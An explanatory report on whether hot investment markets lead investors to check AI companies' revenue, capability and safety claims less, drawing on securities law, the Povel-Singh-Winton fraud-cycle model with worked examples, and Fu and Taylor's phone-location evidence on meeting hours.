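# Do Investment Booms Weaken Due Diligence on AI Companies' Claims?

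## What due diligence is and which claims AI companies make

Due diligence is the checking of a company's claims and prospects that an investor, lender or underwriter (a bank that sells a company's new shares to the public) does before committing money. It may include reading the accounts, calling customers, trying the product and looking into the founders' pasts. This takes time, and an investor racing others for a deal has little of it. People therefore worried long before artificial intelligence that investors may check less of what companies tell them in a hot market, meaning a period or sector in which much capital competes for few deals. The usual signs of a hot market are high deal volume or high valuations, and AI companies are raising money in such a market now.

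Whether investment booms weaken due diligence matters to many people who will never buy a stake in an AI company. An engineer who takes part of her pay in stock, a hospital choosing a supplier and a ministry deciding whose model to use can seldom inspect the company themselves. When they see that well-known funds have just invested a billion dollars, they may assume the funds investigated first. Outsiders benefit from that check if it was thorough, but if the funds hurried because rivals were bidding, outsiders are relying on a much weaker check than they suppose.

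Even a funding round's reported size and valuation need careful reading. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, raised $65 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but investors had committed $15 billion of that earlier, according to PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026), a quarterly survey by a data firm and the US venture industry's trade association. The round's $965 billion valuation reflects the highest price in the round, and some investors may have paid less.

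### Who checks, and when

A young company usually undergoes its first serious scrutiny in a private funding round. One fund, the lead investor, agrees a price with the founders in a short and mostly non-binding document. The fund's lawyers and accountants then review the company's contracts, accounts and ownership records. The founders also sign a list of factual statements about the company, and the investors may be able to claim damages if any statement is false. Smaller investors in the same round commonly rely on the lead investor's work, so when a press release names fifteen investors, only one may have investigated the company.

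Lenders focus more narrowly on whether the company can repay. They look at cash, collateral and existing debts, and usually require regular financial reports throughout the loan. Auditors are independent accountants who give an opinion on whether a company's yearly accounts follow accounting standards and are free of material error. Their opinion covers the financial statements, not benchmark scores or safety policies. Many small private companies are not audited until an investor or lender insists on it.

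When a company sells shares to the public, its underwriters have a particular reason to be careful. Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue over a false statement in the offering documents. The company has almost no defence, but its underwriters and directors can escape liability by showing that they made a reasonable investigation, which lawyers call the due diligence defence. No equivalent rule applies to the lead investor in a private round, who mainly risks the fund's money and reputation.

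The two routes to capital also differ greatly in what a regulator sees beforehand. Most private fundraising in the United States uses Regulation D, a set of exemptions for sales to institutions and wealthy individuals. Companies that use it generally file a brief notice with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The lawyer Rezan Bilge Nisli explains in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* that the SEC does not routinely review the materials these companies show to investors. A public offering requires a registration statement, on Form S-1 for most US companies, with audited accounts and a list of risk factors. SEC staff read the statement and send comments, and the company cannot complete any sale until it takes effect.

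Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, is a current example. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), estimates that the company had raised $141 billion by then, none of it through a registered sale of shares. Investors have thus put the largest sums in the history of venture capital into unregistered sales, which get no prior review. Registration does not certify a company's claims either. Every prospectus must state that the SEC has not ruled on its accuracy, and the staff who comment on a draft look for gaps and inconsistencies but do not rerun the company's tests.

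The main anti-fraud provisions, Section 17(a) of the 1933 Act and Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 with its Rule 10b-5, apply to founders raising money privately as well as to listed companies. But fraud in a private company is less likely to be discovered. Nisli points out that it may stay hidden for some time if no investor or whistleblower comes forward. The SEC made claims about AI one of its examination priorities for 2026, but its examiners mostly visit firms registered with it, which do not include early-stage startups.

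### Three kinds of claim

AI companies make many claims to investors and the public, and the methods for detecting false ones vary considerably. The examples in the table are invented, and the costs are rough estimates.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would show it false | Who could find out | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | "Customers pay us $50 million a year" | Contracts, invoices and bank records that do not add up to the figure | Auditors; investors with access to the books | Days or weeks of accountants' time |
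| Capability | "Our software completes 95% of orders without human help" | Trials that the company does not control; logs of staff doing the work | Employees; customers; technical testers | An afternoon for a simple product, a large budget for a frontier model |
| Safety | "We test every model for dangerous abilities and hold back any that fail" | Missing or contrary test records; a serious incident | Employees; outside testers with special access | Months of specialist work; for some risks no accepted test exists |

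Investors can easily detect invented revenue by calling the customers to check that they exist. It is harder to detect revenue figures that mislead because of how they are defined. Startups often quote measures, such as annual recurring revenue, that accounting standards do not define, and these can mislead even when every invoice is genuine.

To check a claim about what an AI system can do, an investor has to test the system itself. Elsayed (2026) argues in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* that exaggeration about AI thrives because outsiders struggle to verify technical claims. A demonstration shows a system's output but not how it was produced. The SEC alleges, for example, that the founder of one shopping app had engineers process orders by hand while investors watched. The testing needed also depends on the claim. One success proves that a system can do a task, but showing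 that it succeeds 95% of the time takes many trials, chosen by someone other than the company.

AI companies make two kinds of safety claims and tend not to separate them. Some are about conduct, such as that the company tested the model before release, gave outsiders access, or has a team with the power to delay a launch. Anyone allowed to see the company's records can check these claims almost as easily as an invoice. Others are about risk, such as that a model is very unlikely to help an amateur make a weapon. A clean test result shows only that the testers did not get the model to do this with the methods and time they had. If the claim is wrong, people may find out only when the harm occurs.

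Errors about safety also harm different people than errors about revenue do. An investor who is misled about revenue overpays, and so has a strong reason to spend money on checking it. Much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on people who own no part of the company, so an investor who could easily pay for a safety check may see little point in it. Safety claims can also mislead through understatement. Mowshowitz complained that the Anthropic filing played down the danger of the technology, and with it the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal business. That is one reader's judgement, and auditors and underwriters have no standard procedure for settling it.

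### AI washing and material misstatement

AI washing is overstating or inventing the use or abilities of AI in a product or business. The term comes from "greenwashing", the older word for false environmental claims. Elsayed sorts the practice into types, including invented AI (an ordinary rules-based program sold as "AI-powered") and overstated autonomy (a service that relies on people but is advertised as fully automatic and 99% accurate). Other companies use words like "smart" with no technical detail, add a basic model that changes no outcome, or hide known failures and manual review. The last type concerns safety, where a company publishes a pledge on AI ethics with no policy, board or audits to back it. Elsayed gives no count of how common each type is.

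Only some exaggerated claims are unlawful. The legal test is whether the company made a material misstatement, which US courts define as a false or misleading statement of fact that a reasonable investor would, with substantial likelihood, consider important. If a founder tells a fund that her software completes 95% of orders on its own when contractors complete nearly all of them, she has made a material misstatement, because the claim is factually false and the company's value depends on it. If she instead calls her software revolutionary, courts generally treat the claim as promotion that no reasonable investor relies on, because it can't be measured. If she predicts that revenue will triple next year and it doesn't, the forecast is lawful as long as she believed it and did not hide facts that undercut it.

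Nisli notes that marketing is harder to distinguish from misstatement when a company exaggerates a real ability than when it invents one. A great many AI products have some real ability that a company could exaggerate. To prove that a material misstatement is fraud under Rule 10b-5, the accuser must also show that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. There will therefore always be far fewer fraud cases than instances of AI washing, and the number of cases can rise or fall with prosecutors' zeal even when the amount of AI washing stays the same.

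### The size of the boom

Companies and investors worldwide put $581.7 billion into AI in 2025, including acquisitions and public offerings, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). That was 130% more than in 2024. Private investment made up $344.7 billion of the total, and the number of private deals above $1 billion rose from 15 to 28.

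The pace has since increased. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) counted $560.4 billion of venture investment worldwide, across all sectors, in the first half of 2026. The full-year record is $750.9 billion, set in 2021. KPMG counted another $170.9 billion in the third quarter, according to Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026), which brings the nine-month total to about $731 billion. Trackers differ in what they count, and the newsletter writer Ruben Dominguez (2026) reports a lower total of $698 billion for the same months in *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*.

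Most of this money goes to AI, especially in the United States. AI companies received 65.4% of the $320 billion that US venture firms invested in 2025, according to the trade association NVCA (2026). In the first half of 2026, they received 86% of $412.7 billion, according to PitchBook-NVCA. The worldwide share is lower, at almost two thirds in the third quarter, according to Crunchbase figures in International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026).

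The fall in the number of deals in Dominguez's title fits the definition of a hot market fairly well, because investors are competing to put a lot of money into a small number of companies. Rounds of $100 million or more accounted for 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half of the year. PitchBook-NVCA found that median valuations were above their 2021 peaks at every stage, and more than double those peaks for the youngest and most mature companies. Investors valued Anthropic at $350 billion and, three months later, at $900 billion before counting the new money. The survey also found that the time between rounds has shortened, especially for AI companies, and that high published valuations can intensify competition to invest in the most sought-after companies.

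These conditions might lead investors to check less, but they do not show that any investor has done so. A fund can work faster by hiring more people, or may already know a company well from the previous round.

A boom is not necessarily a bubble, which economists usually define as the part of a price that expected future cash flows cannot justify. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) concludes that AI is a real technological revolution with bubble-like pricing in some segments. Whether investors check less when they compete is a separate question from whether AI is overpriced, because a fairly priced sector can still contain companies whose claims nobody tested.

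## Theory: why investors may check less in a boom

An investor who checks less in a boom may be acting rationally. Checking takes money and time, and it is worth doing only if the result might change the decision. When almost every company in a sector deserves funding, most investigations confirm what the investor already thought. *Booms, Busts, and Fraud* (Povel, Singh and Winton, 2007) models what happens when the companies know this too. In the model, waves of fraud occur in good times even though every investor is rational.

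### The model

Firms in the model come in two types. A good firm earns its investor an average profit of Ng, and a bad one loses Nb. The manager knows the firm's type, but the investor knows only µ, the share of good firms among those seeking funding. A high µ represents good times. Every manager wants funding because running a funded company brings status and other private benefits, worth C, even if the investor loses everything.

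Each investor meets one firm and sees a free public report about it, such as its accounts or a press release, which looks either good or poor. Good firms produce a good report with probability γ, and honest bad firms with a lower probability β. The manager of a bad firm can commit fraud, which raises the chance of a good report by δ. A manager who commits fraud loses f, which covers the effort and the risk of punishment. Even with fraud, bad firms produce good reports less often than good firms (β + δ is less than γ), so the report always carries some information.

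A rational investor allows for cheating. If a share φ of bad firms cheat, the probability that a firm with a good report really is good follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

µ̂ = µγ / [µγ + (1 − µ)(β + φδ)]

The numerator counts the good firms with good reports, and the denominator counts all firms with good reports. More cheating makes the denominator larger, so a good report becomes less convincing. A corresponding formula gives the belief after a poor report.

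The investor then has three choices:

- Refuse the firm, for a payoff of zero.
- Check the firm at a cost of m, which economists call monitoring, and fund it only if it is good. The expected payoff is µ̂Ng − m.
- Fund the firm unchecked, for an expected payoff of µ̂Ng − (1 − µ̂)Nb.

Checking a firm is better than funding it unchecked if m is less than (1 − µ̂)Nb, the expected loss from a bad firm, and better than refusing it if m is less than µ̂Ng. Checking is therefore the best choice at middling levels of confidence. An investor who is nearly sure that a firm is bad refuses it without checking, and one who is nearly sure that it is good funds it without checking. *Bank Competition and Credit Standards* (Ruckes, 2004) found a similar pattern in a model of lending, where banks screen borrowers most when the economic outlook is middling. In expansions, they screen little, compete hard on price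 and lend to weaker borrowers.

Fraud cannot help a bad firm that the investor checks, because the check reveals the truth. It helps only if the firm is more likely to be funded without a check after a good report than after a poor one. Povel and colleagues derive five regimes from this, ordered from the worst times to the best.

### A worked example

In this example, Ng and Nb both equal 1, so a good firm gains as much as a bad one loses. γ is 0.8, β is 0.3 and δ is 0.3, so fraud doubles a bad firm's chance of a good report from 30% to 60%. The last two columns of the table show the share of good firms at which each regime applies, first for a cheap check (m = 0.1), then for a more expensive one (m = 0.3).

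| Regime | What the investor does | Bad firms that cheat | Good firms, if m = 0.1 | Good firms, if m = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-Trust | Checks or refuses every firm | None | Below 77.1% | Below 46.7% |
| Skeptical | Checks some firms with good reports and funds the rest unchecked; checks or refuses those with poor reports | Some, rising as times improve | 77.1–87.1% | 46.7–63.6% |
| Trust-Signals | Funds all firms with good reports unchecked; checks or refuses those with poor reports | All | 87.1–94.7% | 63.6–82.4% |
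| Optimistic | Funds all firms with good reports unchecked, and some with poor reports; checks the others | Some, falling as times improve | 94.7–96.9% | 82.4–89.1% |
| Fund-Everything | Funds every firm unchecked | None | Above 96.9% | Above 89.1% |

Suppose that 80% of firms are good and a check costs 0.1. The investor will fund a firm without checking it only if she is at least 90% sure it is good. If no bad firm cheated, 91% of the firms with good reports would be good, and she would fund them all without checking. Every bad firm would then want to cheat. But if they all did, only 84% of the firms with good reports would be good, and she would check every one, which would make cheating pointless. In equilibrium, 18.5% of bad firms cheat. The investor is then exactly 90% sure that a firm with a good report is good, and she checks some of these firms.

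If a check costs 0.3 and the firms stay the same, the investor needs to be only 70% sure of a firm to fund it unchecked. A good report makes her 84% sure even if every bad firm cheats, so she funds every firm that has one without checking, and every bad firm cheats. Tripling the cost of a check raises the share of bad firms that cheat from about 19% to 100%.

If 90% of firms are good, the same rise in cost has the opposite effect. With the cheap check, a good report makes the investor 92% sure that a firm is good, even when all bad firms cheat, so she funds it without checking. A poor report leaves her only 82% sure, so she checks, and every bad firm cheats to avoid that check. With the expensive check, she needs to be only 70% sure to fund without checking, and even a poor report leaves her 72% sure if no firm cheats. She therefore funds every firm, so bad firms have no reason to cheat,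 and the share that cheat falls from 100% to zero.

Fraud therefore rises and then falls as investors become more optimistic. When investors are gloomy, they check every firm or refuse to fund any, so a false report gains nothing. As they grow more confident, they begin to trust good reports, and firms can benefit from faking them. When investors are so confident that they would fund a firm even with a poor report, the firm has no reason to lie. Povel and colleagues suggest that this is why accounting fraud in the 1990s was more common at telecom firms than at internet firms, which were even more fashionable.

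Fraud can fall even as investors fund more bad firms. When 90% of firms are good, the investor with the cheap check funds 60% of the bad firms she meets, and the investor with the expensive check funds all of them. The expensive check therefore leads to two thirds more bad firms being funded, but anyone who counted only fraud cases would report an improvement.

The hump also moves with the cost of checking. If a check costs 0.1, all bad firms cheat when 87–95% of firms are good; if it costs 0.3, they all cheat when 64–82% are good. Above a cost of 0.5, no investor ever checks, and all bad firms cheat when 43–67% of firms are good, a mediocre market where the average firm roughly breaks even. So in this model, fraud is a feature of good times only because investors can check, and when checks are cheap they stay watchful until times are very good.

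The model assumes that each investor deals with one firm and faces no rivals, and that a check costs the same in a boom as in a slump. It also assumes that a check reveals the firm's type with certainty, although Povel and colleagues need to assume only that a check is more accurate than the public report and less distorted by fraud. Calling customers to confirm revenue fits this weaker assumption reasonably well. Some safety claims have no accepted test, which in the model is equivalent to a checking cost too high for any investor to pay.

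In the basic version of the model, only bad firms cheat. In an extension, good firms can also cheat, and if checks are cheap enough, good firms do so in worse times than bad firms do. A good firm's manager would rather have investors check the firm than refuse outright to fund it, and an embellished report can persuade them to check. Investors have little reason to object, because these reports direct them to firms that deserve funding.

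### Why fraud surfaces after the boom

In the model so far, everyone knows the share of good firms. In practice, investors and managers have to guess it from recent experience, and their guesses lag behind events. Povel and colleagues therefore assume that the economy can be in one of two states, one where most firms are good and one where far fewer are, and that nobody can directly observe which state it is in.

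Suppose 98% of firms are good during the boom and 60% once it has ended, a check costs 0.1, and everyone thinks there is an 80% chance that the boom is still on. They then expect about 90% of firms to be good. Investors fund good reports unchecked, and every bad firm cheats, so people expect just under 10% of all firms to be cheating. The true figure is 2% if the boom is still on, but 40%, about four times what they expected, if it has ended without anyone noticing.

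Fraud thus peaks when the quality of firms has fallen but confidence has not, and it comes to light when the firms fail to deliver and people investigate. The managers who commit fraud are surprised as well, because each knows only about their own bad firm. Fraud also makes good and poor reports harder to tell apart, so investors learn more slowly that conditions have changed.

A wave of scandals after a boom is therefore weak evidence that investors were foolish, because they may have made reasonable decisions on the information they had and still funded many frauds.

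### When disclosure and cheaper checks increase fraud

After such a wave, governments often require companies to disclose more, or make it easier for investors to check them. In the model of Povel and colleagues, either measure can increase fraud.

More informative reports can lead more firms to cheat. In the earlier market, 80% of firms are good and a check costs 0.1. If a new rule makes an honest bad firm look good only 25% of the time instead of 30%, investors can trust a good report more, which makes a false one more valuable. The share of bad firms that cheat then rises from 18.5% to 35%. The extra cheating exactly cancels the benefit of the rule, as about 36% of bad firms show a good report both before and after it. Povel and colleagues warn that the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, the US accounting law of 2002, may have led more firms to cheat and investors to check less.

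This result depends on the rule making honest reports more accurate without making false ones harder to produce. A rule that also makes fraud more costly can reduce fraud. In the example, fraud stops once its cost to the manager exceeds 30% of the private benefit of getting funded, because cheating can raise the chance of funding by at most 30 percentage points. Below that level, raising the cost leaves the share of bad firms that cheat at 18.5%, because investors respond by checking fewer of the good reports.

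Cheaper checking increases fraud only in very good times, when investors trust good reports and check only firms with poor ones. If 95% of firms are good, lowering the cost of a check from 0.12 to 0.10 raises the share of bad firms that cheat from 61% to 93%, because they have more to fear from a poor report. In the Skeptical regime, where investors check some of the good reports, cheaper checking reduces fraud. To use these results, a regulator would need to know which regime the market was in, but nobody can directly observe the share of good firms.

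### Competition for deals

Fu and Taylor (2024), in *Due Diligence and the Allocation of Venture Capital*, give two reasons why checking a company has greater drawbacks in a hot market. When there are many attractive deals, each hour investors spend on one company is an hour they can't spend on another. Competition among investors also means that every extra week of checking raises the chance that a rival who checks less will close the deal first.

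The risk of losing the deal can matter far more than the accountants' bill. Suppose a good report has made an investor 90% sure that a firm is good, and that gains and losses are still both 1. If she funds it unchecked, her expected loss from a bad firm is 0.1. If she checks first, a rival takes the firm in the meantime with probability q, so she loses an expected gain of 0.9q. Once q is above about 11%, she should not check even if checking is free.

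Competition for future deals may also discourage checking. Aran and Packin (2025) argue in *Due Diligence Dilemma* that venture funds used to compete mainly on price and now compete heavily on being pleasant to founders. A fund known for slow, intrusive questions may not hear about the next promising company. It would therefore have a reason to check less even when no rival was close to signing the current deal.

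Founders who have signed a term sheet, the short document that sets out the price, have often promised not to seek other offers for some weeks. Competition between investors should therefore weaken the checks a fund makes before signing, such as trying the product and talking to customers, more than the lawyers' and accountants' review that comes afterwards. *Due Diligence* (Daley, Geelen and Green, 2024) models a buyer who investigates only after the seller has accepted an offer, as is usual in takeovers. In the model, the buyer does too much due diligence, and the paper's estimates suggest that the excess is economically significant.

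Inderst and Müller (2003), in *The Effect of Capital Market Characteristics on the Value of Start-Up Firms*, also predict less screening, but for a different reason. In their model, an investor has money for one project, and if she rejects a bad one, she returns to the market to look for another. The value of screening is the probability that the project is bad, multiplied by the sum of the investment she saves and the value of searching again. When many investors compete for few founders, searching again is worth little, so she gains less from rejecting a bad project.

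This second effect is limited, because rejecting a worthless project saves the investor's money however crowded the market is. If she is about to invest $100 million and there is a 10% chance that the project is worthless, screening is worth at least $10 million, and few investigations cost that much. Competition is much more likely to stop her from checking if a rival can take the deal while she checks.

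A boom can also leave investors less time to check each company. Aran and Packin cite Douglas Cumming and Jeffrey MacIntosh, who argued after the dot-com crash that money can flow into venture funds faster than the funds can find experienced managers. Each manager then looks after more companies and spends less time on each. This assumes that the supply of experienced managers is roughly fixed, which is more plausible early in a boom than later. Cumming and MacIntosh also found that funds turn to more mature companies in booms. These companies have track records and need less scrutiny, so a fund that spends less time on each deal may still check it just as well.

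### Relying on other investors

When several funds invest in the same company, all of them benefit if one discovers a fraud, but the one that looks for it bears the cost. Aran and Packin call this a collective action problem. Funds take the presence of respected investors as a sign that a company is sound, which the venture investor Bill Gurley called "proxy due diligence". *When Venture Capital's Speed Runs Ahead of Its Due Diligence*, a short version of Aran and Packin's argument on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes each fund as assuming that the others have already checked.

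Suppose five funds each put $20 million into a company, there is a 10% chance the company is worthless, and a $3 million investigation would show whether it is. The investigation is worth $10 million to the group but only $2 million to any single fund, which is less than it costs. If the funds cannot agree to share the cost, none of them will investigate.

Whether an investor will pay for an investigation depends on the size of its stake. If one fund puts in $50 million, the investigation is worth $5 million to that fund alone, so it will pay for it. Smaller investors can then rely on the lead investor instead of repeating its work. Relying on others is therefore harmful mainly when the lead investor has not investigated either, perhaps because it trusted well-known investors from an earlier round.

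The smaller investors would need to know whether the lead investor really checked, and they usually can't find out. *Understanding Venture Capital Syndication in Information Technology Sectors* (2026) points out that investors can't easily observe a prospective partner's diligence effort before they have worked together, so they look at whom the partner has invested with before. A past partnership shows that two funds trusted each other, but it doesn't show how thoroughly either fund investigates companies, let alone how thoroughly it investigated this one in a hurry.

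A boom makes free-riding worse if it brings more investors with smaller shares into each round, or if it leaves funds less time to ask one another what they checked. It doesn't necessarily do either. A round with a single dominant investor has no free-riding problem, even in a boom.

### The search for a few large winners

Venture funds make most of their money from very few companies. Aran and Packin cite data in which about 6% of investments bring in around 60% of returns. At those rates, a fund that put $1 million into each of 100 companies and got back $200 million would receive $120 million from six of them, or $20 million each. Missing one of those six would cost the fund $19 million in profit, while investing in a complete fraud would cost it $1 million. If careful checking made the fund miss one of the six, the fund would have to avoid 19 frauds to make up the lost profit.

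The law does little to change this calculation. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, partnership agreements often protect a fund's managers from liability unless they were grossly negligent or deliberately did wrong. Customers or employees of a failed company would find it even harder to sue.

The argument assumes that a fund can't lose more than it invested, that it spreads its money over many companies, and that checking for fraud makes it miss winners. The third assumption is the most doubtful. Aran and Packin distinguish the risk that a new idea fails, which venture funds exist to take, from the risk that the founder is lying. A fund can invest in an unproven technology and still call the bank to confirm the company's balance. It loses a winner only if the call takes too long or offends the founder, so the third assumption depends on competition for deals.

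The argument also applies much better to small early investments than to the huge rounds that take most of the money in the AI boom. A twentyfold gain on Anthropic's $900 billion valuation would require the company to be worth $18 trillion. An investor at that valuation must expect a smaller multiple and could lose billions of dollars on a single false claim, so she has much more reason to check than a fund making its hundredth $1 million investment.

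### Regulators in good times

Regulators may also relax in a boom. *The Stock Market Response to a "Regulatory Sine Curve"*, a Federal Reserve discussion paper (Sun, Tam and Young, 2020), measures attention to financial regulation by counting articles about it in three large US newspapers since 1900. The count jumped in the Great Depression, after the dot-com crash and in the recession that began in 2007. Since 1985, coverage has tended to rise when economic growth falls, with a correlation of −0.57. For articles on investigations and enforcement alone, the correlation is −0.60.

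These counts measure what regulators do only indirectly. Frauds tend to be discovered in downturns, and journalists write about them, so coverage could rise even if regulators were no stricter than before.

Sun and colleagues also model why oversight might relax. A regulator chooses how many firms to investigate, and managers then decide whether to overstate their earnings. The crucial assumption is that a manager can often hide an overstatement in good times by borrowing or drawing on spare cash, but cannot in a recession. An investigation in good times therefore catches fewer cheats for the same cost, so the regulator investigates less and more managers cheat.

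To study the effect on share prices, Sun and colleagues set the chance of detecting a cheat at 2.4% a quarter in good times and 3.7% in bad times. They set the chance that a manager with poor earnings overstates them at 6% in good times and 4% in bad times. These figures come from earlier research and records of legal action, and they are inputs to the model, not evidence for it. The difference in oversight is fairly modest. At those rates, a cheat would go undetected for about ten years on average if good times never ended, and about seven years in a permanent recession.

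Investors may partly make up for relaxed regulators. Weaker enforcement lowers the expected penalty for fraud, and in Povel and colleagues' model this can make cheating worthwhile where it was not before. But in the Skeptical regime, where some bad firms already cheat, investors respond by checking more of the favorable reports. Sun and colleagues' paper also concerns the published earnings of publicly traded companies. Private funding rounds get no routine review even in bad times, so there is less oversight to relax.

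### Rational investors or carried-away investors

All these explanations assume that investors know roughly what they are giving up when they check less. The older and simpler view is that investors overestimate a fashionable sector, stop asking hard questions and come to regret it. The two views are compatible, and Povel and colleagues note that bouts of excessive optimism would make the fraud cycle in their model more extreme. But it matters which is the main cause, because warnings might help overly optimistic investors but will do little for those who skip checks to avoid losing deals to rivals.

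Returns offer one way to tell the two apart. In Fu and Taylor's model, an investor decides how much to learn about a startup and then how much to invest in it. If she learns less, she invests too much in some companies and too little in others, so the return on the last dollar she invests varies more. The average of that return is the same however much she learns, because a rational investor's errors cancel out. The variance of its log is 1/(ν₀ + τ), where ν₀ is the precision of what she knew at the start and τ is the precision that due diligence adds. If ν₀ is 1 and τ falls from 3 to 1.5, the variance rises from 0.25 to 0.4.

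Carried-away investors overestimate companies more often than they underestimate them, so where they check little, returns should be lower on average and more spread out. But investors who dislike risk may put less money into companies they have not checked, which would raise the average return on those deals. A single boom also proves little, because in the model of Povel and colleagues, rational investors all lose together when good times end without warning. It is safer to compare deals that investors made in the same months with different amounts of checking.

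Another test is whether investors check less when checking is harder or more likely to lose them the deal. If they are weighing these drawbacks against the benefits, they should check less when they are busy, when the company is far away or when rivals want the same deal, even within one sector at one time. Simple enthusiasm for a sector would reduce checking in all its deals, near or far. Evidence of the first pattern would show that investors are making trade-offs, though they might still be overestimating what the companies are worth.

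The hump shape is of limited use for this purpose, because Povel and colleagues' result depends only on how confident investors are, not on whether their confidence is justified. If investors wrongly believe that nearly every firm is good, they will fund everyone, and again no firm needs to lie. A drop in fraud in the hottest sectors would count against a simple theory of mania, which might predict that fraud keeps rising as a market gets hotter, but it would not show that investors' confidence was justified.

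The most direct test is to see how investors respond when due diligence turns up bad news. *Due Diligence Failure as a Signal Detection Problem* describes an experiment on people deciding whether to buy a company. The value they first attached to the deal affected how much bad news from due diligence changed their valuation and whether they went ahead. This fits the idea that enthusiasm makes buyers discount bad news. However, a rational buyer with good reasons for a high first estimate would also be slower to give up. The result is evidence of irrationality only if people had no good reason for their first valuation. To settle the question for venture capital, researchers would need records that funds seldom publish, covering deals in which due diligence found a serious problem, including those the fund then abandoned.

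## Measurements of how much investors check

Without the funds' own records, researchers have to measure indirectly how much investors check. Fu and Taylor used location data from phone apps to estimate how many hours investors and startup employees spent at each other's offices before about 22,000 US deals made between January 2018 and January 2023. The figures below come from their November 2024 draft. Their 2025 version, a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, reaches the same conclusions.

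### Counting meetings by phone

The anonymous data covered roughly 80% of US smartphones and usually gave each phone's position every five to ten minutes. Fu and Taylor assumed that a phone belonged to a fund's employee if it appeared within 200 metres of the fund's office on at least five working days in each of two months. They dropped phones whose owners seemed to work for more than five companies, since these people were probably delivery workers or other regular visitors. They identified startup employees in the same way.

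They measured due diligence by totalling the meetings between a fund and a startup in the 18 months before the investment. A meeting counted when a fund employee's phone stayed within 200 metres of the startup's office for at least ten minutes, or a startup employee's phone stayed that long near the fund's. They excluded visits of more than five hours, and pairs of companies with more than ten visits in a month. If several colleagues visited on the same day, only the longest stay counted.

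The sample includes only lead investors, and it leaves out funds that already owned part of the company, which might visit for other reasons.

Fu and Taylor measured how hot conditions were at three levels. For the whole market, they counted venture deals per quarter. For a sector, they divided the number of deals that year in one industry and at one growth stage by the average for the previous two years. For a single deal, they counted how many other funds met the startup each month while the investor was considering it.

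### Less time in hot markets

Investors spent less time in meetings when the sector was hotter, when more rivals were meeting the startup, when the investors themselves were busier and when the startup was farther away.

| Change | Meeting hours | Deals compared |
|---|---|---|
| Sector deal volume up by one standard deviation (0.39, or 39% of its usual level) | 15–34% fewer | 432–526 |
| Twice as many rival funds meeting the startup per month | 13% fewer | 691 |
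| Twice as many recent deals per investment professional at the fund | 22% fewer | 671 |
| Twice the distance between the two offices | 35% fewer | 774 |

The sector result is the most useful for judging booms because different sectors heat up at different times, which let Fu and Taylor compare deals that closed in the same month. The relationship was negative in all five versions of the test, though the evidence was fairly weak in two.

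The result for rival funds is more fragile. When Fu and Taylor took account of how busy the investor was, instead of how far away, the 13% shrank to about 4%, which could easily be due to chance. Part of the link may also come from how they counted rivals, which was from the investor's first meeting with the startup to the closing of the deal. If founders see most funds in the last few weeks, an investor who arrives late will have few hours of meetings and many rivals per month, even if nobody hurried her.

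For the market as a whole, the correlation between the number of deals and the median meeting time was −0.33. It was −0.45 after Fu and Taylor shifted the series by a quarter to allow for the delay between meeting a startup and closing the deal. The correlation between quarterly changes was −0.66 with the shift but only −0.06 without it. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the data cover about 14 quarters and the result depends so much on timing. Meeting times were especially low from the second quarter of 2021 to the first quarter of 2022, when deal volume was very high, and they rose sharply after the market fell.

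Fu and Taylor acknowledge that this evidence doesn't prove that hot markets cause investors to check less. A hot sector might, for example, attract founders whom investors already know. But they cite some similar evidence from takeovers. A 2019 study by Daniel Wangerin measured diligence as the time between signing and completing an acquisition, and found less of it where competition was stronger.

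### What the phones miss

The best independent figure for the amount of diligence comes from *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2016), a survey of 885 investors at 681 venture firms. Fu and Taylor quote an average of 118 hours per deal from this survey. The phones recorded an average of 32 hours for only the 1,015 deals with any recorded meeting, and half of those deals had 4.3 hours or less. For the other 95% of the sample, the phones recorded nothing, either because nobody met in person or because the data missed the meetings.

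The tests of hot sectors and rival funds use only deals with recorded meetings, and these deals are not typical. In half of them, the investor's and startup's offices were within 2.5 kilometres of each other, while the median distance in the full sample was about 700 kilometres. At such short distances, an investor's lunch near a startup's office could be recorded as a meeting. Shared buildings cause similar errors. *How Does Active Involvement Benefit Investors?* (Fu, 2025), a dissertation, uses the same phone data to study visits after the investment. To address these errors, it counts only stays of at least 30 minutes and repeats the analysis without buildings that several companies share.

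Mistakes like these probably add noise to the results more than they produce them, because investors have no obvious reason to eat lunch near startups less often in hot sectors. The data also match other sources in some respects. Fu and Taylor estimated that startups pitched to fewer than ten investors in 56% of rounds, and a survey of founders found 57%.

A more serious problem for studying false claims is that investors don't necessarily verify anything at a meeting. An investor can spend three hours at a startup just listening to the founder's plans. She can also confirm the company's bank balance, read its contracts and call its customers without visiting its office. The phone data miss this work, along with video calls and meetings in restaurants.

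Fu and Taylor point out that their measure would still track total diligence perfectly if investors cut every activity in the same proportion. An investor who usually spends 118 hours on a deal would then spend between 78 and 100 when sector volume rose by one standard deviation. But an investor in a hurry may well drop the second office visit and keep the call to the bank, and her chance of missing a false revenue figure could then stay the same. If she drops the call instead, that chance could rise by much more than 34%.

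### The effect of the pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic began in the middle of the sample period. Investors moved many meetings to video, so recorded hours would have dropped even if they had checked companies as carefully as before. Deal volume then rose sharply in 2021, when many people were still avoiding offices. Some of the link between busy markets and short meetings could therefore be a coincidence.

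When Fu and Taylor left out the quarters before 2021, the correlation became stronger, reaching −0.85 with the one-quarter shift. But this left only about eight quarters, and the Omicron wave came during the period of lowest recorded hours. The 18-month window could also distort the comparison. For a deal that closed in mid-2021, the window starts at the beginning of 2020 and includes all the lockdowns, but for a deal at the end of 2022, it starts in mid-2021. Recorded hours could have risen between those dates with no change in how investors behaved. The distortion may be small, because in half of the deals with recorded meetings, the last was within about two months of the investment.

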